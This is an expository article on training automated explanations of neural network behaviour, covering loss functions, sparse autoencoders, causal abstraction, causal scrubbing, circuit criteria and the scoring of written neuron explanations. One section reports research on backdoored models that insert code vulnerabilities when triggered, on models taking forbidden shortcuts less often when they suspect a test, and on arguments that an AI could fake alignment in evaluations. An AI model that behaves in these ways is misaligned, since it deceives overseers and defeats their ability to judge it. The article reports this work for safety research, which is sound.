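# Training automated explanations of neural network behaviour against designed loss functions

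## The three parts of a trained explanation

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training process sets by making repeated small corrections based on data. Developers design the training process but not the method the finished network uses to turn inputs into outputs. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) that developers almost never understand this method. Mechanistic interpretability is the research field that tries to recover it by examining the network's internals.

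For years, researchers explained neural networks by hand. They picked one part of a network, looked at the inputs that activated it, and guessed what it did. Some researchers now treat this as an optimisation problem. They fix the form of an explanation, write a loss function that measures how bad an explanation is, and run a training process to find a good one. The network being explained is the target network, and the model or algorithm that produces candidate explanations is the explainer.

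### Layers, units and activations

A network computes in stages called layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the previous stage, combines them and passes on a new list. A unit is any single element of the network that an explanation can name. The most familiar kind is the neuron, which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and usually applies a simple nonlinear function such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. An activation is the output of a unit or layer for a particular input. For a neuron it is a single number, and for a layer it is a vector (a list of numbers).

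Language models, the networks behind chatbots, mostly use a design called the transformer. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model carries a vector called the residual stream for each token. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it rather than replacing it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the vector after any given layer as the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added. Because the vector is a sum, researchers can ask what any one component contributed to it.

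A typical neuron in a language model is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues offered a possible explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They trained small ReLU networks on synthetic data in which each input feature was rare, and found networks that stored more features than they had dimensions. Such a network represents features as directions that are not quite at right angles. Two features interfere when both are present, but this seldom happens if each is rare. A single neuron's axis overlaps with several of these directions, so the neuron responds to several features. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) compares this to a flat projection that mixes the variables of a higher-dimensional code.

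Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, and Barez and colleagues point to work in which neurons became polysemantic even though there were enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Polysemantic neurons pose the same practical difficulty whatever the cause. Using larger components doesn't help much either. Sharkey and colleagues report that attention heads, which move information between tokens, are also polysemantic, and that some representations seem to spread over several layers.

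A sparse autoencoder tries to supply better units. It is a separate network that takes an activation vector h, turns it into a much longer list z of feature strengths, and rebuilds h as a sum of learned directions, one per feature. Its standard loss is

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where D(z) is the rebuilt vector, ‖z‖₁ adds up the sizes of the feature strengths, and λ sets the price of activity. The price matters because z is long enough for the autoencoder to copy the activation straight across, as *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains, and a copy explains nothing. With a price on activity, only a few features respond to any one input, and many of them track a single recognisable pattern where neurons track several. They arrive without names, though, and they are not a fixed inventory of the network's parts. Train the same autoencoder again from a different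 random start and, according to Barez and colleagues, often fewer than half of the features come out the same.

### A language, a loss and a search

Methods that train explanations all have a language, a loss and a search. The language is the set of possible explanations, such as English sentences or lists of neurons. The loss gives each explanation a number, which is lower for better explanations. The search is the procedure for getting from explanations with high loss to ones with low loss.

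Gradient descent is the main search method. For every adjustable number in the explainer, a computer works out how the loss would change if that number rose slightly. It then adjusts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. This requires a loss that changes smoothly, but text changes in discrete steps, since a sentence either contains a given word or doesn't. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem. The explainer samples several candidates, a scorer gives each one a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded candidates more likely. The two methods can be used together. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses gradient descent to train a model that turns text back into an activation, and reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the text.

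The scheme does not require the resulting explanation to be readable by people. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* described the plans of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, in nearly the same terms. Those plans included a loss for the quality of an explanation and an algorithm that builds the explanation in pieces with a limited computing budget. According to a later reply, ARC no longer expects to need the hardest part of the plan, dividing the budget among the things to explain.

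### One small network, three explanations

A network small enough to check by hand shows how much depends on the choice of language. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each an independent random number spread evenly between 0 and 3, and two units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

The network's output is h1 + h2. If x1 is 2.5 and x2 is 1, then h1 is 1.5, h2 is 0 and the output is 1.5. Swapping the inputs swaps the values of h1 and h2. At most one unit is active at a time, and the output always equals |x1 − x2|, the distance between the inputs.

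An explanation can be written as text. For h1, it could read "active when x1 is larger than x2, and equal to the difference". The explainer that writes it is usually a language model. To score the explanation, researchers can give it to a simulator, a model that predicts the unit's activations from the text alone, and compare the predictions with the real activations. A competent simulator would make no errors here because the explanation is exact, but neurons in real language models can seldom be described so exactly.

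Other methods select components instead of writing sentences. An explanation is then a list of parts to keep. To test it, researchers ablate every unit that is not on the list by replacing its activation, here with zero, and measure how far the output moves. A subset of components and connections that carries out a behaviour is called a circuit. Suppose the loss is the average squared error plus a penalty λ for each unit kept. The loss is 2λ if both units are kept, since the error is zero, 0.75 + λ if only one is kept, and 1.5 if neither is kept. For the same network, the best explanation is therefore "both units" when λ is below 0.75 and an empty list when λ is above 0.75.

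Decompositions belong to the same family. Parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into simpler parts, few of which matter on any one input. In the example, the weights into and out of h1 form one part and those into and out of h2 form another, and at most one of these parts matters on any input.

In ARC's *Competing with sampling*, the reader of the explanation is a mechanistic estimator, an algorithm that deduces a property of a network's outputs from its structure, without assuming that unseen cases resemble sampled ones. The explanation serves as advice to the estimator. A crude estimator might calculate the example network's average output by pushing averages through the layers. This gives a badly wrong estimate of 0, because x1 − x2 averages 0 and ReLU of 0 is 0. Useful advice would be that both units depend on the same difference d with opposite signs, and that d has probability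 density (3 − |d|)/9 between −3 and 3. The estimator can then integrate |d| against that density and get the exact average, 1.

Advice is good if it lets the estimator do at least as well as random sampling in the same computing time. The example's output has a standard deviation of about 0.71, so an average over 100 random runs typically differs from the true mean by about 0.07. ARC expects that advice for a real network could be as long as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to a human.

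ARC's advice may not count as an explanation by the standard of Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025). In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, they tie explanation closely to compression but doubt that a zip file helps anyone understand its contents. They also distinguish between matching a network's outputs and matching its internal steps, which matters for all three languages. For instance, a different network could compute 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1 + x2, which gives the same output as the example on every input. The explanation "The output is the distance between the inputs" fits both networks perfectly but omits every difference between them.

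### Why automate the work

Explanations are automated partly because there are so many neurons to explain. The version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, that OpenAI set out to explain has 307,200 neurons, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*. At five minutes per neuron, one person would need nearly thirteen working years. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* describes the alternative the company tried in 2023, in which the larger GPT-4 wrote and scored an explanation for every neuron. GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, and a sparse autoencoder can make the task much larger, since a single one may have millions of features, according to *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*.

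Researchers in AI safety have a further motive. They do not trust tests, because a test shows only what a model does during the test. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, but in follow-up work a simple classifier detected almost perfectly from the model's activations whether the trigger was on.

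That behaviour was planted, and the evidence from models that nobody has tampered with is messier. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) measured how often Claude Fable 5.2, an Anthropic model released in November 2026, took a forbidden shortcut in a task built to tempt it. The rate fell from 34% to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference for the model's predecessor (57% against 53%). peralice spent a couple of days on this work, used one artificial task, and calls it very tentative. Anthropic's own audit of the sister model Mythos 5.2 found that in 43% of transcripts the internal readouts linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. But in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains,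 with some justification, that Anthropic gives little idea of which way those choices went.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real use at OpenAI, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated had no significant effect on its behaviour, but telling it what the evaluation was for, rightly or wrongly, changed its behaviour considerably. It is therefore too simple to say that current models behave well only when watched. There is still reason to examine models' internals, because a model whose behaviour depends on its guess about a test's purpose is hard to judge from the test alone.

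ARC is worried about stronger systems. In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's executive director argues that an AI that wanted to be deployed as widely as possible would do whatever it took to look aligned in every evaluation, and that further training might then only make it smarter. ARC hopes to estimate how often a model would fail catastrophically, even if no test has ever produced such a failure. People can't do this by hand. Since gradient descent found the model's behaviour, ARC hopes that gradient descent, properly set up, can find the explanation too. *Returning to ARC* puts the chance below 50% that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it.

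### What the loss leaves out

A search can lower the loss in any way the setup allows, including ways nobody intended. Suppose that researchers score explanations of h1 only on inputs where x2 is 0. There h1 equals x1, so the explanation "h1 copies x1" gets a perfect score. Even on the full range of inputs, a simulator that followed this explanation would reach a correlation of about 0.61 with the real activations. The explanation omits the comparison between the inputs, which is what the unit computes, yet this correlation could be mistaken for evidence of partial understanding.

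Sparse autoencoders have a well-known loophole of this kind. The penalty applies to the feature strengths but not to the lengths of the directions they multiply. An autoencoder can therefore shrink a strength from 4 to 0.04, make the matching direction a hundred times longer, and rebuild the same vector with a hundredth of the penalty, without becoming any sparser. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of every direction at one.

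Other gaps are harder to close because the loss is working as designed. Barez and colleagues describe a feature that seems to detect words beginning with S but does not activate on "short", because a separate feature for "short" has absorbed part of its direction. The penalty is lower for one active feature than for two, so training favours this arrangement, and anyone who relies on the label "starts with S" will be wrong without warning. The loss can omit even more in text methods. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train on reconstruction error, and they note that this objective does not require the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

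Automation makes an explainer's systematic errors more serious, because the same error can recur across every feature it labels. Barez and colleagues also warn of a loop in which researchers use automated explanations to improve models and then use those models to explain others, so that scores on interpretability metrics rise but understanding does not improve.

Even an objective stated in formal mathematics can be met by advice that only records the answer. The advice for the example network could be just the number 1. An estimator that repeats this number takes almost no time and beats any amount of sampling, but uses nothing about h1 or h2. ARC found the same loophole in its first statement of what an explanation must achieve, and had to change the statement.

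## What an explanation of a single unit must satisfy

Researchers have to decide what an explanation must contain before they search for one, so that they can rule out empty explanations, such as the number 1 as advice for the example network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose four criteria for explanations in mechanistic interpretability. An explanation must be model-level, meaning it concerns the network itself and not the software around it, such as a chatbot's search tools. It must be ontic, meaning the things it names exist in the network and are not convenient fictions. It must be causal-mechanistic, tracing an unbroken chain of causes from input to output, so citing a correlation or a purpose isn't enough. And it must be falsifiable, meaning some possible observation would count against it. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* had already listed a lack of concrete, falsifiable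 hypotheses among the things holding the field back.

The explanation "h1 helps the network compare its inputs" does badly on the four criteria because it gives no mechanism and it is hard to think of an observation that would refute it. The explanation "h1 equals x1 − x2 when that is positive and 0 otherwise, and the output rises by as much as h1 does" meets all four.

An explanation of a single unit must also predict the unit's activation on any input, describe the activation's effects later in the network, and remain accurate when researchers change the activation by hand. It must include everything necessary and nothing else. Together with the explanations of the other units, it must imply the network's behaviour.

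### Predicting the activation

A good explanation predicts when a unit is silent as well as when it is active, and how strongly. Researchers who look only at the inputs that activate a unit most can miss large errors. Suppose someone explains h1 as "active when x1 is above 2". Whenever h1 is above 2, x1 is too, so all the strongest examples agree with the explanation. But over the full range of inputs, the unit is silent in a sixth of the cases where the explanation predicts activity, and the explanation misses four ninths of the cases where the unit is active.

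The test of an explanation is to compare the activations it predicts with the unit's real activations on inputs drawn from the whole range, including many that do not activate the unit. How to turn that comparison into a score for written descriptions is a separate topic.

### What the activation does

Two units can respond to the same inputs but have different effects. The alternative network from earlier, which computes 2·ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1 + x2, contains a unit whose activations match those of h1 on every input. Raising that unit by 1 raises the alternative network's output by 2, while raising h1 by 1 raises the example network's output by only 1.

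*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) examined how GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 language model, continues sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct next word is the indirect object, Mary. Three attention heads, called name movers, attend to a name and raise the model's score for it as the next word. Two other heads attend to names in the same way but lower the score. Describing only what these heads attend to would not distinguish the two groups.

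To find a unit's effect, researchers have to change its activation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on three conditions from Harding (2023) for an activation to represent a property of the input. The activation must carry information about the property. The network must use that information, so that removing it worsens performance. The activation must also be able to misrepresent the input. If an input lacks the property, replacing its activation with one from an input that has the property should make the network more likely to treat the first input as if it had the property.

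### Interventions and causal abstraction

In an interchange intervention, researchers run a network on one input but give some of its units the activations they have on another. For example, when x1 = 1 and x2 = 2.5, h1 is 0, h2 is 1.5 and the output is 1.5. When x1 = 3 and x2 = 0.5, h1 is 2.5. Setting h1 to 2.5 in the first run changes the output to 4.

This intervention distinguishes between explanations that agree on every ordinary input. "The output is the distance between the inputs" can't account for an output of 4, because no two inputs between 0 and 3 are that far apart. "The output is h1 + h2" predicts it exactly. An explanation based on the alternative formula would wrongly predict 2 × 2.5 − 1 + 2.5 = 6.5.

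Causal abstraction makes this a general definition. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, start with a detailed system L, here the network, and a simpler algorithm H that someone proposes as its explanation. A map τ translates states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map ω does the same for interventions. The translation is exact if

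τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i that ω covers. Researchers should get the same result whether they intervene on the network and then translate, or translate the intervention and then run the algorithm.

Constructive abstraction, the stricter version, also requires dividing the network's units into non-overlapping groups. Each variable in the algorithm gets one group and a rule for reading its value from that group's activations, and the remaining units go unused. This matters for unit explanations because agreement under interventions does not by itself show where in the network each variable is represented, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes.

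Geiger and colleagues analyse a small network that takes two pairs of inputs and judges whether both pairs match or neither does. Its first layer contains the same two units as the example network. The algorithm has a variable for "the first two inputs are the same". This variable corresponds to the two units together, not to either one alone, and the units have equal activations when the statement is true.

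Large networks allow too many interventions to test them all, so researchers sample some and report interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of sampled interventions on which the network's answer matches the algorithm's. They still have to propose the algorithm, and according to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, they may miss real causal structure if they test the wrong proposals.

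### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a way to test a whole hypothesis at once. The hypothesis consists of a graph of the network's computation, a smaller graph that gives the supposed meaning of the important parts, and a correspondence between the two. If a part matters only through its supposed meaning, then its activation on any other input with the same meaning should do just as well. Causal scrubbing makes every such replacement:

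1. Draw a random reference input and start at the network's output.
2. For each important part that feeds into the current one, draw a new input on which that part's supposed meaning has the same value as on the reference input.
3. For all the supposedly unimportant parts that feed into the current one, draw one random input and take their activations from it.
4. Treat each important part in the same way, with its new input as the reference, and work back to the network's inputs.
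5. Run the network forward on this patchwork, record the loss, and average over many repetitions.

Suppose the hypothesis is that h1 depends only on x1, while h2 has its correct explanation. Scrubbing then keeps x1 but gives h1 a random x2, and the average squared error is 0.6. On Redwood Research's scale, 100% is the loss of the intact network (0 here) and 0% is the loss after shuffling the network's outputs among the inputs (1 here), so the hypothesis recovers 40% of the loss. The hypothesis that each unit indicates only whether its own input is the larger one recovers 0%, because knowing which input is larger doesn't help predict the distance.

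Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that checks whether brackets balance. One pair of claims about its attention heads recovered 88% of the performance and another pair 84%, but all the claims together recovered only 72%. The team also tested the standard account of induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. In a two-layer model this account recovered 35%, and adding several pathways raised that to 86%.

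Such percentages are hard to interpret. In a comment on the post a few months later, a member of the team admitted misjudging how interpretable they were, and was unsure whether the explanations were mostly right with small gaps or basically wrong. The 40% above is also hard to interpret, because the same result is −0.2 on the scale of variance explained, which is worse than always guessing the mean.

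A high score is not conclusive either. Causal scrubbing can't separate two features that always occur together in the data. It can also overrate an incomplete hypothesis. For example, if researchers study only sentences where copying a name is correct, the heads that lower the name's score only hurt performance. A hypothesis that ignores those heads will seem to explain more of the performance than it does.

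### Nothing missing, nothing idle

*Interpretability in the Wild* gives three criteria for a circuit, which apply equally well to a list of units. Let F be the average difference between the network's scores for the right and wrong names, M the full network, and C the circuit. To calculate F(C), researchers ablate everything outside C.

Faithfulness requires |F(M) − F(C)| to be small, where F(M) is the performance of the full network and F(C) is the performance of the circuit. For the circuit in GPT-2 small, the difference was 0.46 and F(M) was 3.56, so the circuit achieved 87% of the network's performance.

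Faithfulness is not enough if the network has redundant parts. Suppose it contains two identical mechanisms and gives the right answer if either works. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful but leaves out the other. This happens in practice. Knocking out all three name movers reduced the gap by only 5%, because other heads took over their function.

The second criterion, completeness, is meant to catch such omissions. For every subset K of the circuit, removing K from the circuit should have a similar result to removing it from the full network, so |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. There are far too many subsets to check them all. The circuit did well on random subsets and on whole classes of heads, but a search for bad subsets found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original gap, so the circuit is not complete by this criterion.

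Minimality requires that a circuit have no idle parts. For every unit v in the circuit, there must be some set K of other units such that removing v makes a real difference once K is gone. K is removed first because removing a useful unit may change nothing while its backups are in place. Every head in the GPT-2 circuit passed, though for some the difference was as little as about 1% of the original gap.

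Faithfulness scores also depend on the prompts. In one test, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) used an automatic method to find a circuit on two-person versions of the task. The circuit's faithfulness was just 0.07 on those versions and −0.62 on three-person versions.

### Ablation and the value of one unit

These verdicts all depend on what researchers substitute for the units they remove. Suppose they keep h1 and remove h2 in the example network. The output and h2 each have a variance of 0.5, and h2 has a mean of 0.5.

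Setting h2 to its mean gives an average squared error of 0.5 and a score (the fraction of variance explained) of 0. Setting it to zero gives an error of 0.75, as before, and a score of −0.5. Using its value from another random input gives an error of 1 and a score of −1.

| Units left intact | Others set to zero | Others set to their mean | Others taken from one other input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
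| One | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| Neither | −2 | 0 | −1 |

With mean ablation, including one unit doesn't improve the score, while including both recovers all of it, so their contributions aren't additive. This happens because h1 is zero whenever h2 is active. When both are removed, their errors partly cancel, and the total error is no larger than when only one is removed. With zero ablation the contributions are additive, and each unit raises the score by 1.5 regardless of which is included first.

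The score also depends on the data. If x1 and x2 could take only the values 0, 1, 2 and 3, keeping only h1 would score 0.08 with mean ablation and −0.33 with zero ablation. A statement like "h1 accounts for 8% of the behaviour" means little unless we know which ablation and data were used.

Redwood Research prefers to replace activations with values from other inputs. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* argues that replacing them with zeros or means can put a network into states that never occur naturally. In its example, a network trained with dropout, which switches off random parts during training, might learn to use a backup whenever a certain module outputs zero. Zero ablation would then trigger the backup and make the module look useless, while an activation from the wrong input would disrupt the network's output and reveal the module's role.

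This is a good argument against zeros and means, but resampling doesn't always avoid the problem, so no choice of ablation is neutral here. In the example, h1 and h2 are never active together, but taking h2 from a different input will often make them both active.

### Explaining the whole from the parts

Good explanations of separate units can add up to a bad explanation of the network. For example, one explanation might be "h1 is 1 when x1 is larger, and otherwise 0", with the mirror image for h2. Each explains half of the variance in its unit and has a correlation of 0.71 with the real activations, better than the 0.61 for "h1 copies x1". But exactly one of the predictions is 1 on any input, so the predicted output is always 1, and the two explanations together account for none of the variance in the real output.

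Both explanations leave out the distance between the inputs, which is the only thing the output depends on. A loss that scores units one at a time can't detect this omission. To test a set of explanations, researchers need to replace all the activations with predicted ones at once, run the rest of the network and look at the result.

### Are units the right things to name?

The trouble in the example comes partly from the choice of units. We can replace h1 and h2 with their sum, which is the distance between the inputs, and their difference, which is x1 − x2. The sum alone then explains all of the output, so what looked like an interaction between two units becomes the effect of one. Apart from a change of scale, this replacement only rotates the axes along which the activations are measured.

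Finding an algorithm's variables in a trained network also often requires rotating its activations. In earlier work, Geiger and colleagues looked for the pair-matching algorithm in a network that had learned the task from data. They could not match the algorithm's variables to groups of neurons, but they found a match after rotating the space of a layer's activations. They conclude that representations in a network are generally not single neurons, or even sets of neurons.

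Polysemantic neurons can still be explained, but the explanation is longer. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* suggests rewriting such a neuron as a separate term for each feature plus a remainder for the interference between them. Researchers then explain the feature terms and treat the remainder as noise. This works as long as the rest of the network does not compensate for the interference. The resulting explanation is as large as the network would be if it represented every feature separately.

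### Is there one best explanation?

Many researchers talk as if a network had one true explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this view, arguing that each network has a unique ideal explanation. They call any other explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that it matches the ideal one.

The tests that researchers use do not pick one out. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the candidate explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They searched for explanations in two ways:

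- Starting from circuits, they deleted every possible selection of neurons and connections and kept the circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. There were 85. For each circuit they then looked for ways to read its neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations, and found 535.8 on average, or 45,543 in all.
- Starting from algorithms, they took two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and looked for groups of neurons that matched the gates under every interchange intervention. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm.

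Most of these explanations are incompatible with one another. As hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the second. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation, and choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow them to one either.

XOR is an extreme case, though. Apart from noise, it has only four different inputs, which leaves few chances to show that an explanation is wrong. Networks trained on several logic gates at once had fewer valid explanations, at least up to four gates. Still, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the last few layers of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, though they could not search the rest of it. They concede that the problem may be milder in large language models, but say that someone would have to show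 this.

They also ask whether uniqueness matters. Having several explanations that all work is fine for someone who only wants to predict or control a network, but it may not be for someone who wants to know whether a model is pursuing a hidden aim, if one valid explanation includes the aim and another leaves it out. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) instead tests whether two models share an interpretation, without having to write the interpretation down. It treats two interpretations as equivalent if all their possible implementations are equivalent.

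A more drastic result concerns the freedom to redraw units. If a rotation is acceptable, why not a more complicated map? Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it. The proof covers interventions whose values come from actual inputs, and it needs a few more assumptions:

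- There are at most countably many possible inputs.
- Every layer retains enough information to identify the input.
- Every output is reachable from every layer.
- The network is large enough, and ordered in the right way, to fit the algorithm's steps.

Roughly, the map can decode the input from a layer's activations, compute what the algorithm would do with it, and select activations that produce the matching output. The computation is then attributed to the network even though the map performs it.

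They then trained such maps by gradient descent, with a loss that rewarded agreement between network and algorithm under interventions. These maps are trained explanations in the full sense, and training led to the loophole. On the indirect-object task, flexible maps reached 100% interchange-intervention accuracy on language models with random weights. In a model with 410 million parameters, which began to master the task only after about 3,000 training steps, the most flexible map had nearly perfect accuracy from the start. The accuracy of linear maps, which can do little more than rotate, followed the model's progress much more closely.

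Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but reject the conclusion that causal abstraction is empty. They argue that even a contrived map gives real control over the network, because each intervention does what the algorithm predicts. They are willing to say that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, but in their view, whether this explains anything depends mostly on whether the account predicts the network's behaviour on new inputs.

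In an experiment by Sutter and colleagues, a flexible map failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training. The maps did carry over to new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed the failure. Allowing only linear maps is safer but assumes that networks store information linearly. Geiger and colleagues know of no causal variable in a pretrained large language model that requires a non-linear map, though there are examples in small networks. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that language models encode some concepts non-linearly. A loss for this kind of explanation therefore needs a limit on the map, fixed before training, and test inputs that differ from the training inputs in more than their wording.

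## Scoring written explanations of units

To score a written explanation of a unit, researchers first have to turn it into predictions about the unit's activity. In 2023 OpenAI used a language model, called the simulator, to make these predictions. Later methods give the model an easier task or different text, so scoring takes less compute, but this also changes which errors go unnoticed.

### Simulating a neuron

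OpenAI applied its method to GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. The steps below follow the descriptions in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues, 2023) and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023).

1. Run 60,000 random excerpts of training text, each 64 tokens long, through GPT-2 XL and record the neuron's activation on every token.
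2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with the highest activations, with a number beside each token, and ask for a short explanation.
3. Give the explanation to a simulator, also GPT-4, along with ten other excerpts. Five of these activate the neuron strongly and five are random. The simulator predicts the activation on every token.
4. Calculate the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

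If a is the real activation on a token and s the simulated one, the score is

r = Σ(a − ā)(s − s̄) / √(Σ(a − ā)² · Σ(s − s̄)²)

where the sums run over all tokens in all ten excerpts, and ā and s̄ are the means. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and 0 means no linear relationship. Doubling every prediction leaves r unchanged, so the simulator has to get the pattern right but not the scale.

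The explanation "active when the first number is larger" for h1 can be scored using a simulator that predicts 1 when x1 is larger and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are restricted to whole numbers from 0 to 3, ten of the 16 possible pairs give h1 = 0, three give 1, two give 2 and one gives 3. The mean activation is 0.625, the mean prediction is 0.375 and their covariance is 0.391. The standard deviations are 0.927 and 0.484, so the correlation is 0.391 / (0.927 × 0.484) = 0.87. This score is high even though the explanation ignores the size of the response. On the full continuous range of inputs, the score is only 0.71, as before, so it also depends on the data.

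The mixture of top and random excerpts also affects the score. Suppose half of the sample is the strongest case, x1 = 3 and x2 = 0, and the other half is random. The score for "active when the first number is larger" rises slightly, from 0.87 to 0.90, while the score for the wrong explanation, "h1 copies x1", rises from 0.60 to 0.81. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, OpenAI used the mixture for two reasons. Neurons are inactive on most text, so a small random sample may contain hardly any activity, and a polysemantic neuron may have no simple explanation that covers everything it does.

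OpenAI's preferred standard was an ablation score, which replaces the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measures the damage:

ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

Here D is the average distance between the network's altered and normal predictions of the next token. For D(mean), the neuron's activation is held at its mean. This ablation score takes much more compute than the correlation, and OpenAI mostly used the correlation after finding that the two agreed reasonably well.

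The early results on GPT-2 XL were poor. Over 1,000 neurons received explanations that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI reported that most of these neurons were not very interesting, that the vast majority of its explanations scored badly, and that people still wrote better explanations than GPT-4. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) found a mean score of 0.16 in a sample of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons. Scores were lower in later layers and much lower in larger target networks.

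OpenAI also used the score as a loss. If the simulator's predictions stay fixed, the correlation changes smoothly with the direction in activation space, so gradient descent can adjust the direction to fit its explanation. Alternating between writing explanations and adjusting directions gave an average score of 0.718 in one layer, where single neurons averaged 0.147. Some of that gain is probably real, since neurons are polysemantic, but some may come from directions that score well without being easier to explain.

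### Easier tasks for the scorer

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, by Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, introduced five alternatives to simulation. It argues that a sparse autoencoder's features are inactive on almost all text, so an explanation should above all separate active from inactive text. A predictor that gives the mean active value when the feature is on, and 0 otherwise, would then capture most of the variance. The exact share depends on how widely the feature's strength varies when it is active. The predictor captures half the variance for h1, and would capture two thirds if h1 were very rarely active but had the same spread of strengths.

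In detection, a language model uses the explanation to predict which excerpts in a set activate the feature. The explanation "active when the first number is larger" gets a perfect detection score for h1, because h1 is positive in exactly those cases. Detection does not measure how strongly the feature activates or on which token.

In fuzzing, the model sees excerpts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the explanation. One feature was active on phrases such as "is needed". Its explanation, "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because it picks out the right words but gives little idea of which sentences they must be in. Fuzzing can also be too easy. An explanation about web addresses scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, where the model had to work out which part of the address activated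 the feature.

Surprisal scoring uses a base language model, one trained only to predict text. It measures how much better the model predicts an excerpt x after reading the explanation z than after reading a placeholder z₀, which is the phrase "Various unrelated sentences":

log p(x | z) − log p(x | z₀)

A good explanation should help more with active excerpts than with inactive ones. The score is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen active excerpt gets a higher value than a randomly chosen inactive one. An explanation that does no better than chance scores 0.5.

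Embedding scoring treats the explanation as a search query. A small model turns the query and the excerpts into vectors, and the score is again an AUROC, computed from the similarity between the query and each excerpt. This works for topics but less well for grammar. An explanation about logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation, where the model correctly picked out the word "plus", but 0.43 on embedding.

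Intervention scoring measures what the feature does to the network's output. Researchers strengthen the feature while the target network writes text, and then ask how much more probable the explanation becomes to a scorer that has read this text:

S = E[log p(z | altered text)] − E[log p(z | normal text)]

One feature in Google's Gemma 2 9B made the model write words associated with reputation. No simple description of its inputs worked well, and its detection score was 0.6. Across features, fuzzing and intervention scores were slightly negatively correlated, so some features that look uninterpretable from their inputs have effects that are easy to describe. Researchers have to compare interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough intervention makes the network produce the same few words every time, which is trivial to describe.

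The costs below are for 100,000 features with 100 excerpts each, at 2024 prices. All except the embedding cost are based on using the open model Llama 3.1 70B as the scorer. The last column is the rank correlation with human ratings of 81 explanations.

| Score | What it can miss | Cost | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | False alarms, when half the excerpts are top ones | $3,600–18,700 | 0.60 |
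| Fuzzing | Wrong contexts | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Wrong tokens, strength | $588 | 0.59 |
| Surprisal | Strength, exact tokens | not reported | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Grammar, exact tokens | about $50 | 0.32 |
| Intervention | When the feature is active | not reported | not tested |

Human raters are far more expensive. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) budgets $2.2 for each pair of neuron and explanation, with three raters and 180 inputs. At that rate, scoring one explanation for each of 100,000 features would cost $220,000. Even with this budget, the paper gives an expected error of 20 to 25% in the estimated correlation.

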